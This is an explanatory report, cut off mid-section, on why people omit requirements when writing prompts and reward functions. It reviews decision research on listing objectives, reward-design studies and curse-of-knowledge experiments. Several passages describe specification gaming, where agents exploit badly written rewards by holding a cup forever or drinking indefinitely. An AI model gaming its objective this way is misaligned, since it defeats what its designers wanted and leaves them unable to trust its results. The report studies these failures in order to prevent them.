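# Why people writing prompts and reward functions leave out what they care about

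## What counts as leaving something out

People direct AI systems mainly by writing instructions in ordinary language, or by writing a rule that scores the system's behavior and training the system to score highly. They usually want more than they write down. A traveler who asks for an itinerary would also like to be warned about visas, and an engineer who rewards a robot for fetching a cup also wants it to avoid damaging the furniture. Decision researchers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such gaps using different methods and terms, so this section starts by defining the basic terms.

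### Prompts

A language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that produces text in response to text. The input that guides its output is called a prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also counts images and recordings as prompts, but most prompts include some text, and "prompt" here means the written instructions. Some prompts are used once, such as a request for a marketing email. Others are templates, such as an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a different tweet each time.

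An omission matters more when a prompt is reused. Someone who asked for an email can read it and ask again. A developer who builds an application on a language model writes one set of instructions for every user, including users whose situations the developer never pictured. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trip advisor in *What Prompts Don't Say*. The developer specifies the task and a friendly tone, forbids the model from handling bookings and asks it to clarify ambiguous preferences, but doesn't mention weather or entry rules. When a user asks for a week in China in July, one answer may include a reminder about visas and the next may not.

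The visa reminder is a requirement, which means the output must satisfy it whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is a conditional requirement because it applies only to trips abroad, so a developer who tests the advisor only on domestic trips will never see the advisor miss it. The model's default behavior is what it does about visas when the prompt doesn't mention them. The companies that train models choose many of these defaults deliberately. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override.

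### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning a description of its situation. It takes an action and arrives in a new state. The reward function gives a number for each state or action. Training pushes the agent toward the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, one complete run of states and actions. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. For a run of three steps with rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂,

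return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂.

Suppose a robot picks up a cup, carries it across a room and sets it on a table, with each action taking one time step. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A robot that takes one extra step earns only 0.729, so the discount favors speed even though the designer wrote nothing about speed.

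A reward that comes only at the end is called sparse, and agents can find it hard to learn from. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step that ends with the cup in the robot's hand. Delivering the cup now earns 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.76 and ends the run. A robot that picks up the cup and never puts it down earns 1.355 over three steps, about 2.05 over five, and 5 if it continues forever. With no time limit, the best behavior under the new reward function is to keep holding the cup.

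### Omitted, delegated or wrongly encoded

Yang and colleagues define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". They point out that no task has a fixed set of essential requirements, because priorities vary by developer and application.

The second half of the definition concerns what the prompt permits, which can include more than a given model does with it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) shows this difference in models that write code. When the models attempted each underspecified programming task ten times, all ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. In those cases, the description allowed several readings, but the model settled on one. A developer who sees ten matching answers has therefore learned little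 about whether the prompt was complete.

A gap in a prompt can be an oversight or a decision, and the text looks the same in both cases. Leaving things to the system is often reasonable. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks the model to respect "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out the final goal. Someone who wants a bug fixed, for instance, probably does not want the program in a different coding language. Yang and colleagues go further and treat "intentional underspecification" as a possible strategy, since models follow long lists of requirements less reliably than short ones. A writer who omits a requirement on purpose and one who forgets it both rely on the model's default behavior, but only the first has considered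 the requirement.

Encoding a wish wrongly is different from leaving it out, because the person did try to express it. The cup robot's designer, for example, wanted delivery but wrote numbers that reward holding the cup. DeepMind (2020) attributed specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome, to misspecification of the task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm.

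*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied reward functions written by people who knew reinforcement learning. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One participant gave 1 to the state with neither hunger nor thirst, −1 to the state with both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The participant had assigned a reward to every state, but when these rewards are added up over time, the agent gets the highest total by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely.

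Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, make the distinction exact for deterministic tasks with one target trajectory:

- An objective is misspecified if optimizing it does not produce the target.
- It is underspecified if the target is optimal but other trajectories are optimal too.
- It is overspecified if it singles out the target but a smaller objective would have done so as well.

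The cup robot's reward function is misspecified if it includes the holding bonus. Removing the bonus leaves it underspecified if there are two equally short routes to the table and one crosses a wet floor. This notion of underspecification is stricter than the one Yang and colleagues use for prompts, because a second equally short route makes the reward function underspecified even if the designer would be happy with either.

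### Three ways to measure an omission

A prompt or reward function doesn't show what its writer left out, so every study needs some outside standard of what the writer wanted, and researchers have used three.

One standard is the person's own later judgment. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a degree program or a summer internship. The students then checked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about thirty, and matched their own items to the checked ones. A checked item with no match is a recognized objective, one the student endorsed but had not listed. Students failed to list about half of the objectives they checked.

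The master list might lead students to check objectives they didn't care about before seeing it. Checking a box takes almost no effort, and a student who notices many unmatched items may inflate their importance to please the experimenter. Bond and colleagues took precautions. In two of the three studies, they collected the importance judgments days after the checking, when students would be less likely to remember which items were their own. In the internship study, they also added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the rating task. Students gave it 2.9 out of 9 on average, against 6.8 for recognized objectives, so they were paying attention. But the bogus item never appeared on the master list, so it did not test whether students check things too freely. Students left around half of the master list unchecked, which is some reassurance. Generous matching has the opposite effect,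 making the unaided lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers".

This design gives good evidence that people leave out things they themselves care about, but weaker evidence about why, since a student may have forgotten an objective or thought it too obvious to write down. It also cannot show how much harm the omission would cause, because no AI system takes part.

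Yang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving requirements out of prompts. They compiled 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. The requirements came from existing prompts, a language model's brainstorming about possible failures, and errors in sample outputs. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, with every requirement appearing equally often. A script or a second language model checked each output against both the stated and unstated requirements. In a manually checked sample, the model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time on average. For each model, the effect of leaving out a requirement is the difference between its success rate when stated and when unstated. Models met many unstated requirements, but not reliably.

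But the researchers decided what each prompt would omit, so their figures cannot show how often real developers leave out a visa reminder. The study also included no users. The standard of importance was low, since a requirement stayed on the list if one of three annotators thought it mattered.

For reward functions, a computer can work out the consequences directly. Booth and colleagues took each participant's four numbers and ran value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best action in each state by repeatedly updating its estimate of the return available from that state. They did the same for the sparse reward, which counts steps without hunger. A participant's reward function was valid if the two resulting behaviors scored equally on that count for every placement of food and water. More than half of the 30 participants submitted an invalid one. The calculation doesn't involve training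 the agent, so a bad result indicates a problem with the reward function rather than slow or unlucky learning.

This precision requires everyone to agree beforehand on the task metric, the measure of success that the designer really cares about. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a metric is itself hard to specify in many settings, and they studied only one environment. Rani and colleagues used a similar calculation with people who had no AI expertise. They showed participants a video of the desired behavior and gave them a complete list of the six or seven facts that could matter. Such a study can detect a wish that someone encodes badly, but not one that never came to mind, because the experimenters supplied them all.

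### Five possible causes

Explanations for these gaps are scattered across the literature. The five groups below are this report's own, and a single omission can have more than one cause.

1. The requirement never comes to mind. Bond and colleagues cite Benjamin Franklin, who observed in 1772 that the reasons for and against a choice are not all present to the mind at once. In later work, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, separate two failures: not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives, and not thinking deeply enough to name each one within it. If this is the cause, a reminder should help.

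2. It seems too obvious to say. The writer has the requirement in mind, or would produce it at once if asked, but does not notice that the reader might lack it. Psychologists call a related tendency the curse of knowledge: people who know something overestimate how much others know or will understand. The wish to stay in the same coding language fits here.

3. The writer expects the system to fill it in. According to Yang and colleagues, developers commonly start with a minimal prompt, trust the model's common sense, and add instructions when they see something go wrong. How well that works depends on what is missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tested agents that research a question and write up the answer, removing limits on scope or obscuring technical terms lowered answer quality substantially. Removing the user's preferences usually did less harm.

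4. It takes shape only when an output is seen. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, had nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs while setting criteria for judging them. The practitioners kept refining their criteria as they graded, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. On this account the writer had nothing definite to leave out when writing the prompt. It is hard to be sure, though. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that some of the new criteria are reactions to the particular outputs on the screen and not wishes the person would hold in general.

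5. The format cannot carry it, or carries it wrongly. The participant whose agent drank forever is an example of the second. For the first there is a proof. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider rewards that depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier, which is the standard kind. Imagine two states with two possible actions in each, and a designer who finds every combination equally acceptable except taking the second action in both. If the three acceptable combinations all earn the maximum return, then switching to the second action costs nothing in either state, so switching in both costs nothing either. The forbidden combination comes out as optimal too. The designer can still rank it below the others, but only by giving up the condition that the other three are equally good.

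## Listing what you care about before you write

People are bad at listing everything they want, even for decisions they know well and have thought about for days. This limits the obvious remedy for requirements that never come to mind, which is to write them all down before starting on the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from decision research, where people list their objectives, the things they want from a decision. It therefore applies to the listing done before writing a prompt, not to prompts themselves.

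### How much people leave off

In 2008, Bond and colleagues reported three studies that compared the objectives students listed unaided with those they then checked on a master list. The first study used full-time business students, who imagined that they were still choosing a school. They had made that choice recently, so they should have known what mattered to them. The 62 students who completed the forms correctly had written down an average of 7.4 objectives, and then checked 13.6 on a master list of 28. On average, 7.6 of the checked objectives matched nothing the student had written.

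The students were less likely to have missed the objectives that mattered most to them. On average, they had missed 1.4 of their top five objectives, compared with 4.0 of their top ten, and only 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Still, 71% had missed at least one of their top five.

These students ranked their objectives immediately after the matching, so they might have favored the ones they had written. Bond and colleagues repeated the study with students in a weekend executive program and waited about a week before asking for the ranking. In the 70 usable responses, students listed 6.6 objectives on average and missed 7.7, nearly the same split as before. The share who had missed the objective they ranked first rose from 10% to 35%, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The two groups differed in more than the delay, so the delay may not explain the whole rise.

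In the internship study, 28 students who were looking for internships had a week to list their objectives. The researchers told them to come back to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder midweek. On average, the students still listed only 6.8 of the objectives they later checked as relevant and missed 7.9, more than half. Several days later, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The week may have helped a little, but no comparison group had to answer on the spot, so we can't tell.

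Keeney, one of the three researchers, had seen a similar shortfall at Seagate Software. In 1995 he began helping the company, newly formed from about a dozen acquired firms, work out what it was trying to achieve. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, steered them toward areas they had barely touched, such as customers and society, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and the most anyone had named was 23. All twelve had mentioned building a good software organization, but only six had mentioned value to customers.

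The managers agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted. That is a looser test than asking each manager to check the 39 items alone, so the 36% isn't directly comparable with the students' results. The figure is still relevant to anyone writing a prompt for an organization, because even the best-informed executive would have left out 16 of the 39 items.

### Whether the gap is real

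The students may have left items off their lists because they didn't try hard. Bond and colleagues reply that, in that case, those with the shortest lists should have found the most to add from the master list. In the first study, the correlation between the number listed and the number missed was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a conscientious student may both write more items and check more on the master list, which would hide any effect of effort. The Seagate interviews are stronger evidence, since the executives had a strong reason to be thorough and a second chance to amend their lists.

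The other worry is that the master list itself made objectives seem important to people, which the bogus objective couldn't rule out. But Bond and colleagues also had every student in the internship study rate "helps me improve my communication skills", an objective on the master list that only five students had checked. Its average rating was 4.7, about two points below the average for objectives that students had missed and then checked. So seeing an objective on the list was not enough to make students call it important. A student might still rate an objective highly to stay consistent with having checked it, although the researchers kept the responses anonymous.

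The size of the gap also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list had separate entries for a respected company, a prestigious internship and a better resume. A student who wrote "prestige" and matched it to only one of these would seem to have missed the other two. The instructions let students match one item to several entries, and students matched generously, so the way the list was divided probably didn't create the gap. But a list divided differently could give a figure other than half.

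None of the three studies tested whether people who miss objectives go on to make worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge.

### Thinking too narrowly or not deeply enough

Bond and colleagues began their 2010 paper by asking people why they miss so much of what matters to them. Students listed what mattered to them in choosing a poster for their room, checked a list of 36 objectives, and then explained why they had left some off their own lists. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, such as getting stuck on a few aspects. Another 36% described not thinking deeply enough, such as giving the question too little thought. Only 5% considered listing objectives unnecessary.

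People often don't know why they didn't think of something, and these respondents had learned from the question that many others had missed objectives too. Some of the researchers' sorting is also debatable. They counted "didn't think about the obvious things" as narrow thinking, but it could equally describe someone who found those things too obvious to write down.

Bond and colleagues then reanalyzed the 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had listed unaided. If categories made no difference, students should have listed the same fraction of their relevant objectives in each. In the first study of school choice, students listed 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected from an even spread, and 0.58 in their worst, compared with the 1.36 expected.

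This comparison exaggerates the pattern, because a student's best category is best partly by luck. Suppose a student checks eight objectives, two in each of four categories, and had listed four of the eight at random. Only 16 of the 70 ways to pick four objectives out of eight include one from each category. In the other 54, at least one category has both of its objectives listed and at least one has neither, even though the student wasn't thinking narrowly. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence for narrow thinking, and the experiments on remedies are more informative.

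### Headings, examples and challenges

If people think too narrowly, headings that cover the whole range of objectives should help. Bond and colleagues tested this with 158 business students, who again listed their objectives for choosing a school. One group had only blank lines. Another had five headings: professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and other. A third saw four sample objectives at the top of the page.

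Headings raised the average number of objectives listed from 9.2 to 12.7. But when students turned to the master list, those given headings had still missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives, the same as those given blank lines. Bond and colleagues conclude that the headings made lists more specific but not more complete. For instance, a student who would have written "cost" might have written "tuition" and "rent" instead, which makes the list longer but adds little that "cost" didn't already cover.

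Examples did worse. Students who saw examples listed 10.45 objectives, after adjustment for the four printed on the page, and missed 10.8. They did not list reliably more than students given blank lines. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, which may have happened here. However, three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

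Headings looked more useful in a smaller study of 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. On average, the students listed 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 more on a fresh page with five headings. These additions covered 2.9 relevant objectives on the master list that their first lists had missed. But every student got both the headings and a second attempt, so the second attempt may explain much of the gain.

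In the largest experiment, 295 students each listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average. Bond and colleagues then gave each student one of six follow-up requests. One only asked the student to review the list and add anything missing. The other five began with a warning that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

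| Request after the first list | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Four out of five students who only reviewed their lists added nothing. The warning alone raised the average number of additions fivefold, and higher targets raised it further, although students asked for nine fell well short. Adding headings to the warning made no statistically reliable difference. Students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so the additions weren't trivial.

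These results also help answer the earlier objections. The students added their objectives before seeing a master list, so the list can't have suggested them. The objection about effort is partly right. Most students could produce more objectives once someone convinced them there were more to find, so lack of effort did explain part of the gap, though they had stopped because they thought they were finished.

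The table shows how many objectives students added, not how many they still missed. The experiment with headings showed that a longer list can leave out just as many objectives. Bond and colleagues report that even after the more successful requests, students recognized many relevant objectives on the master list that they had not listed. They recommend first listing objectives on your own, then trying to roughly double the number, and only then consulting headings, other people or an existing list.

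### Why rereading a list reveals so little

An incomplete list can look much like a complete one, even to an expert. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this using fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted in 2012). They summarized the experiments in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

Students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. The 93 who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "other". Another 29 saw a version without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put about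 46.8% under "other" if they noticed what was missing. They put 14.0% there, and gave higher estimates than the first group for the branches they could see.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and put 6.0% under "other". Sixteen saw the pruned version and put 21.5% there, when the right figure would have been 44.1%. Expertise seems to have helped somewhat, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%, although Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, though they still didn't adjust fully for what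 was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations. People may fail to think of causes the diagram doesn't show. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and file it under one they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Failing to think of missing causes mattered most, and uncertainty about the branches also contributed.

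The students and mechanics were estimating shares of car trouble, not listing their own wishes, and nobody asked them to look for gaps. Still, the experiments suggest a risk in using headings. A template for writing prompts might have sections for tone, length and format but none for the people the output will affect, and someone who fills in every section may then feel finished. A section marked "other" leaves room for what is missing, but having that category in the experiments didn't lead the students or most of the mechanics to think of what had been left out.

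### Asking a model for the list

The studies so far relied on master lists that researchers had compiled for the purpose. Rani and colleagues also gave participants a complete list of facts to choose from when writing rewards. Someone about to write a prompt usually has no such list, but a language model can produce one for almost any task in seconds.

Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested how good such lists are. They took six published sets of objectives that decision analysts had developed for organizations, on subjects such as evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives on the same subjects. One prompt was a simple request, and another added nine properties of a good set, such as completeness and lack of redundancy. Simon and Siebert rated each set on those properties from 1 to 7 and had the analysts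 behind the published sets review the ratings.

Most of the objectives were sensible individually. The median rating was 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but only 2.75 for completeness. The evacuation lists, each 20 items long, left out risks to emergency responders and the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for self-driving cars left out speed and comfort. Ralph Keeney, whose own work on evacuation was one of the benchmarks, still called the evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create".

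Telling the model what a good set looks like made little difference. Of 54 ratings, 15 rose and six fell. For two of the subjects, Simon and Siebert also gave the model advice on how to think of objectives and an expert's critique of its first attempt. With both the advice and the critique, the lists shrank to six items and became much less redundant, but completeness changed little, going from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

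Many of the low ratings came from means objectives, which matter only because they serve something else, as a self-driving car's response time matters because of safety. An analyst who scores options against both would count safety twice. According to the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), Simon and Siebert conclude that AI can list what might matter but can't yet tell what truly matters. Someone preparing a prompt mostly needs the list, because a missing item is a bigger problem than a redundant one, which is easy to cross out.

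Models have improved a great deal since, so the low completeness ratings may not hold for current ones. Simon and Siebert found similar results when they tried some of their prompts on larger models of early 2025, but those are now old too. They compared only organizational decisions, because personal priorities vary too much for a fair benchmark, and they didn't test whether people who see a model's list miss less.

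They advise people to brainstorm before asking the model, so that its list doesn't anchor them. They didn't test this advice, but it fits the result that sample objectives left students with more gaps. Discussing the matter with a model may also shift people's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes discussing a conflict of values with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their reported value priorities shifted temporarily toward personal concerns. The comparison group read fixed considerations written by the same models but couldn't reply. The finding therefore applies more to conversation than to reading a list once, but it is still a reason for people to write down their own priorities first.

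### An invented example

Suppose that Dana, who is fictional, manages a food bank and wants an AI system to write a report on whether to buy a refrigerated van. Before writing the prompt, she lists what she wants from the report:

- the purchase price and running costs
- a comparison of three or four vans
- a clear recommendation
- no more than four pages
- sources for the figures

She rereads the list and finds nothing to add. Then she reminds herself that first lists are often only half complete, sets a target of ten and works through some headings:

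- Readers: explain why the food bank needs a van at all, since the trustees have never discussed it. Put the recommendation on the first page, because two of them will read no further.
- Content: consider leasing a van, or sharing one with another charity.
- Evidence: give the date of every price. Separate dealers' quotes from estimates.
- Limits: leave out the names of donors.
- Other: nothing.

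Dana now has eleven items. Some only refine what she had already written. Asking for dated prices, for instance, is a more exact version of asking for sources. But her earlier items didn't cover leasing or sharing a van. Without those options, the prompt would have asked for a comparison of vans, and the answer might never have included an alternative to buying one.

None of her headings covers the people who will use the van. The drivers are volunteers, and some may not have a license for a heavier vehicle. She doesn't notice the omission and leaves "other" empty.

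She waits until now to ask a language model what such a report should cover. Its list includes drivers' licenses, which she recognizes at once as important, and resale value, and she adds both. She crosses out advertising space on the side of the van because nobody at the food bank cares about it. When the draft arrives, she may still discover that she wants something no amount of listing would have revealed.

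## Writing for a reader who does not know what you know

A good list of requirements can still become a poor prompt, because the writer has to explain each item to a reader who lacks the background. Dana, the fictional food bank manager, might ask the AI system to "explain why we need the van" without mentioning that last summer's milk deliveries spoiled on the way. She thinks of the spoiled milk whenever she reads the sentence, so the request looks complete to her. The curse of knowledge is one explanation for such omissions, but most of the evidence for it comes from people communicating with or judging other people, so it is unclear how far it applies to prompts.

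### Guessing what less informed people think

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics, where theorists usually assumed that someone with more information can work out what a person with less would conclude. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested that assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiment, 51 business students read short reports on eight real companies, each with ten years of earnings and an outlook for 1980, and predicted each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added and guessed the first group's average prediction, earning a dollar for each guess within 10%.

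The first group had not seen the actual earnings, so the second group should have ignored them. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people fail to do this with a weight, w:

E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = w·E(X|I₁) + (1 − w)·E(X|I₀)

Here X is the company's earnings, I₀ is the information in the original report, and I₁ is that information plus the actual result. E(X|I₀) is the first group's average prediction, and E(X|I₁) is the actual result. The left side is an informed student's guess about the first group. If w is 0, the student has ignored the result, and if w is 1, the student has guessed as if everyone knew it. Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 on average and the company earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that the group predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4.

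The informed students' guesses leaned toward the actual results. Thirteen of the 32 students learned the right answer after each guess, but they were no less biased than the rest. Students who had not seen the results could guess the first group's average without systematic error, so knowing the results caused the bias.

One of the reports suggests how this happens. It said that an acquisition had lowered Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. Someone who knows that earnings rose may see that remark as the obvious clue, but a first-time reader had no particular reason to pick it out. Similarly, someone rereading their own prompt may think a vague phrase clearly describes the result they have in mind.

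Camerer and colleagues also tested whether a market would correct the error. Two groups of nine students, who knew the actual earnings, traded certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone who misjudged that prediction risked losing money. After trading, their guesses were about half as biased as those of students working alone. That figure is rough, because the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies and the traders and the individuals attended different universities. The less biased traders seem to have known they were less biased and traded slightly more often than the others, which may be how the market helped. Someone writing a prompt alone has nobody to correct them like this.

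### The tapping study

The best-known demonstration is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. *Tappers and Listeners* describes how Newton had some participants tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while others tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to get about half of the songs right, according to Think Insights' *Curse of Expertise*, but listeners recognized only three of the 120 tunes, or 2.5%. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocking.

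Newton's dissertation was never published, and most people know the study from short summaries like these. Knowing the song may not be the only reason the tappers were overconfident. They had also chosen it and were performing it, and people may be optimistic about their own performances. The tappers may also not have realized how little a rhythm conveys without the notes, which is a mistake about the medium rather than the listener. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need predictions from people who know the tune but aren't tapping it. Written words also carry far more information than taps, so the gap of almost 50 percentage points is a poor guide to how badly people misjudge a prompt.

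### Overestimating how well a message gets across

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) gave 40 pairs of people 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". The speaker in each pair tried to convey one meaning by tone of voice, then judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers overestimated their success even though the researchers had told them in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

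Schonwlad's article in the university's newspaper, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives the main figures. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences. The article also reports that listeners misunderstood 46% of the sentences that speakers thought had worked, but that would mean speakers failed more often when confident than when doubtful. The numbers make more sense if speakers mistook 46% of their failures for successes and 12% of their successes for failures. In that case, speakers expected listeners to understand about 72% of the sentences, and listeners understood 61%.

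The gap was larger in a preregistered experiment with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022). Each speaker said twelve ambiguous phrases aloud, trying to convey one of four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express ordinary interest or suspicion of an affair. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Speakers thought they had succeeded 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. The experimenters also played the recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans got 35% right, while the speakers, who knew about the language barrier, expected 50%.

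Email removes tone of voice. Kruger and colleagues (2005) studied people who wrote sarcastic messages. According to *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, the writers expected readers to notice the sarcasm because they "heard" it themselves while composing the message. Recipients also overestimated how well they had understood.

The curse of knowledge can't fully explain these results. The email recipients and the Mandarin listeners didn't know the intended meaning, so knowing it can't have made them overconfident. Keysar and Henly also played recordings to overhearers who knew what the speaker meant, and they did not systematically overestimate how well the listener would understand. Trying to communicate seems to add to the confidence. *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness* (Fay, Page and Serfaty, 2010) found that speakers overestimated their success when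 a listener was present but not when they read the sentences alone. Someone typing into a chat window is alone but will get a reply within seconds, so it isn't obvious which situation theirs resembles.

### Experts instructing beginners

All these experiments used messages built to be ambiguous, and most gave people fixed words to say. Studies of experts are closer to the work of writing instructions. Hinds (1999) asked people with different levels of experience to predict how long beginners would take on a task involving voicemail, and the experts underestimated the time. According to a blog post by OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, Hinds then tried two remedies. Asking experts to recall when they were learning didn't help, and neither did giving them a list of common beginner problems.

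The first remedy may have failed because people also misremember their own ignorance. Camerer and colleagues point out that in hindsight people tend to exaggerate how much they knew, which is the curse of knowledge applied to one's past self. The second remedy's failure is more discouraging for prompt writers, because a list of common problems resembles the checklists in prompting guides. However, Hinds's experts were predicting how long a task would take, and a checklist that doesn't improve those predictions might still help someone notice a missing instruction.

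In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners explained to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners did, and fewer concrete ones. An expert's prompt might similarly ask for "a rigorous literature review" where a less experienced writer would specify the databases to search and the years to cover. But abstract wording isn't always a fault. Other research has found that when novices have to apply what they learned to a new problem, explanations from experts help them more than explanations from advanced students.

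### How large the effect is

Tullis and Feder (2023) describe the curse of knowledge as widespread, affecting fields such as medicine, law, education, business and politics. But one of the best-known findings about it in adults turned out to be much weaker than first reported.

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom had adults read a story in which Vicki puts a violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister then moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. She should look in the blue one, because she left the violin there. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container a 34% chance on average, while those who knew only that the violin had been moved gave it 23%.

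Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of this experiment with 3,074 people. The original difference was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and their combined estimate was 0.20. In their largest experiment, the two averages were 22% and 17%. They conclude that the effect may be too small to matter much when people reason about each other in real life. They also question whether the task measures self-centered thinking at all. In one experiment, people gave the red container a higher chance even when they knew the violin was in a purple one.

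This is a good reason to doubt that adults are generally unable to set aside what they know. We can infer less from it about messages, because Vicki's story states exactly what she saw and participants only had to keep track of it. Someone writing a prompt must first notice that the reader doesn't know a fact, without a story to point that out. The gap between 70% and 44% in the Mandarin experiment was also large, though it may have causes other than knowledge.

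The phrase may also cover several different errors. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) tested people for two of them, exaggerating what they knew before learning an answer and mispredicting what someone with a false belief will do. Both errors appeared reliably, but people prone to one were not especially prone to the other. A small effect in the violin task therefore doesn't imply a small effect elsewhere.

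### Saving effort and relying on the reader to ask

A rival explanation is that people know they are leaving things out. Spelling everything out is tiring, and in conversation it is often unnecessary because a confused listener can ask. On this view, a short message is a sensible first attempt that the speaker expects to repair if needed.

Some of the evidence comes from pronunciation. People say a word less clearly when they repeat it, which is reasonable if the listener has already heard it. In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues had speakers describe landmarks on a map to two listeners in turn. Speakers pronounced the names less clearly the second time, even though the second listener had never heard them. They also did so after a listener had told them that the landmark wasn't visible, so the reason probably wasn't that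 they didn't know what the listener lacked. It would be simpler for speakers to choose how carefully to speak based on what they themselves remember, and wait for the listener to object.

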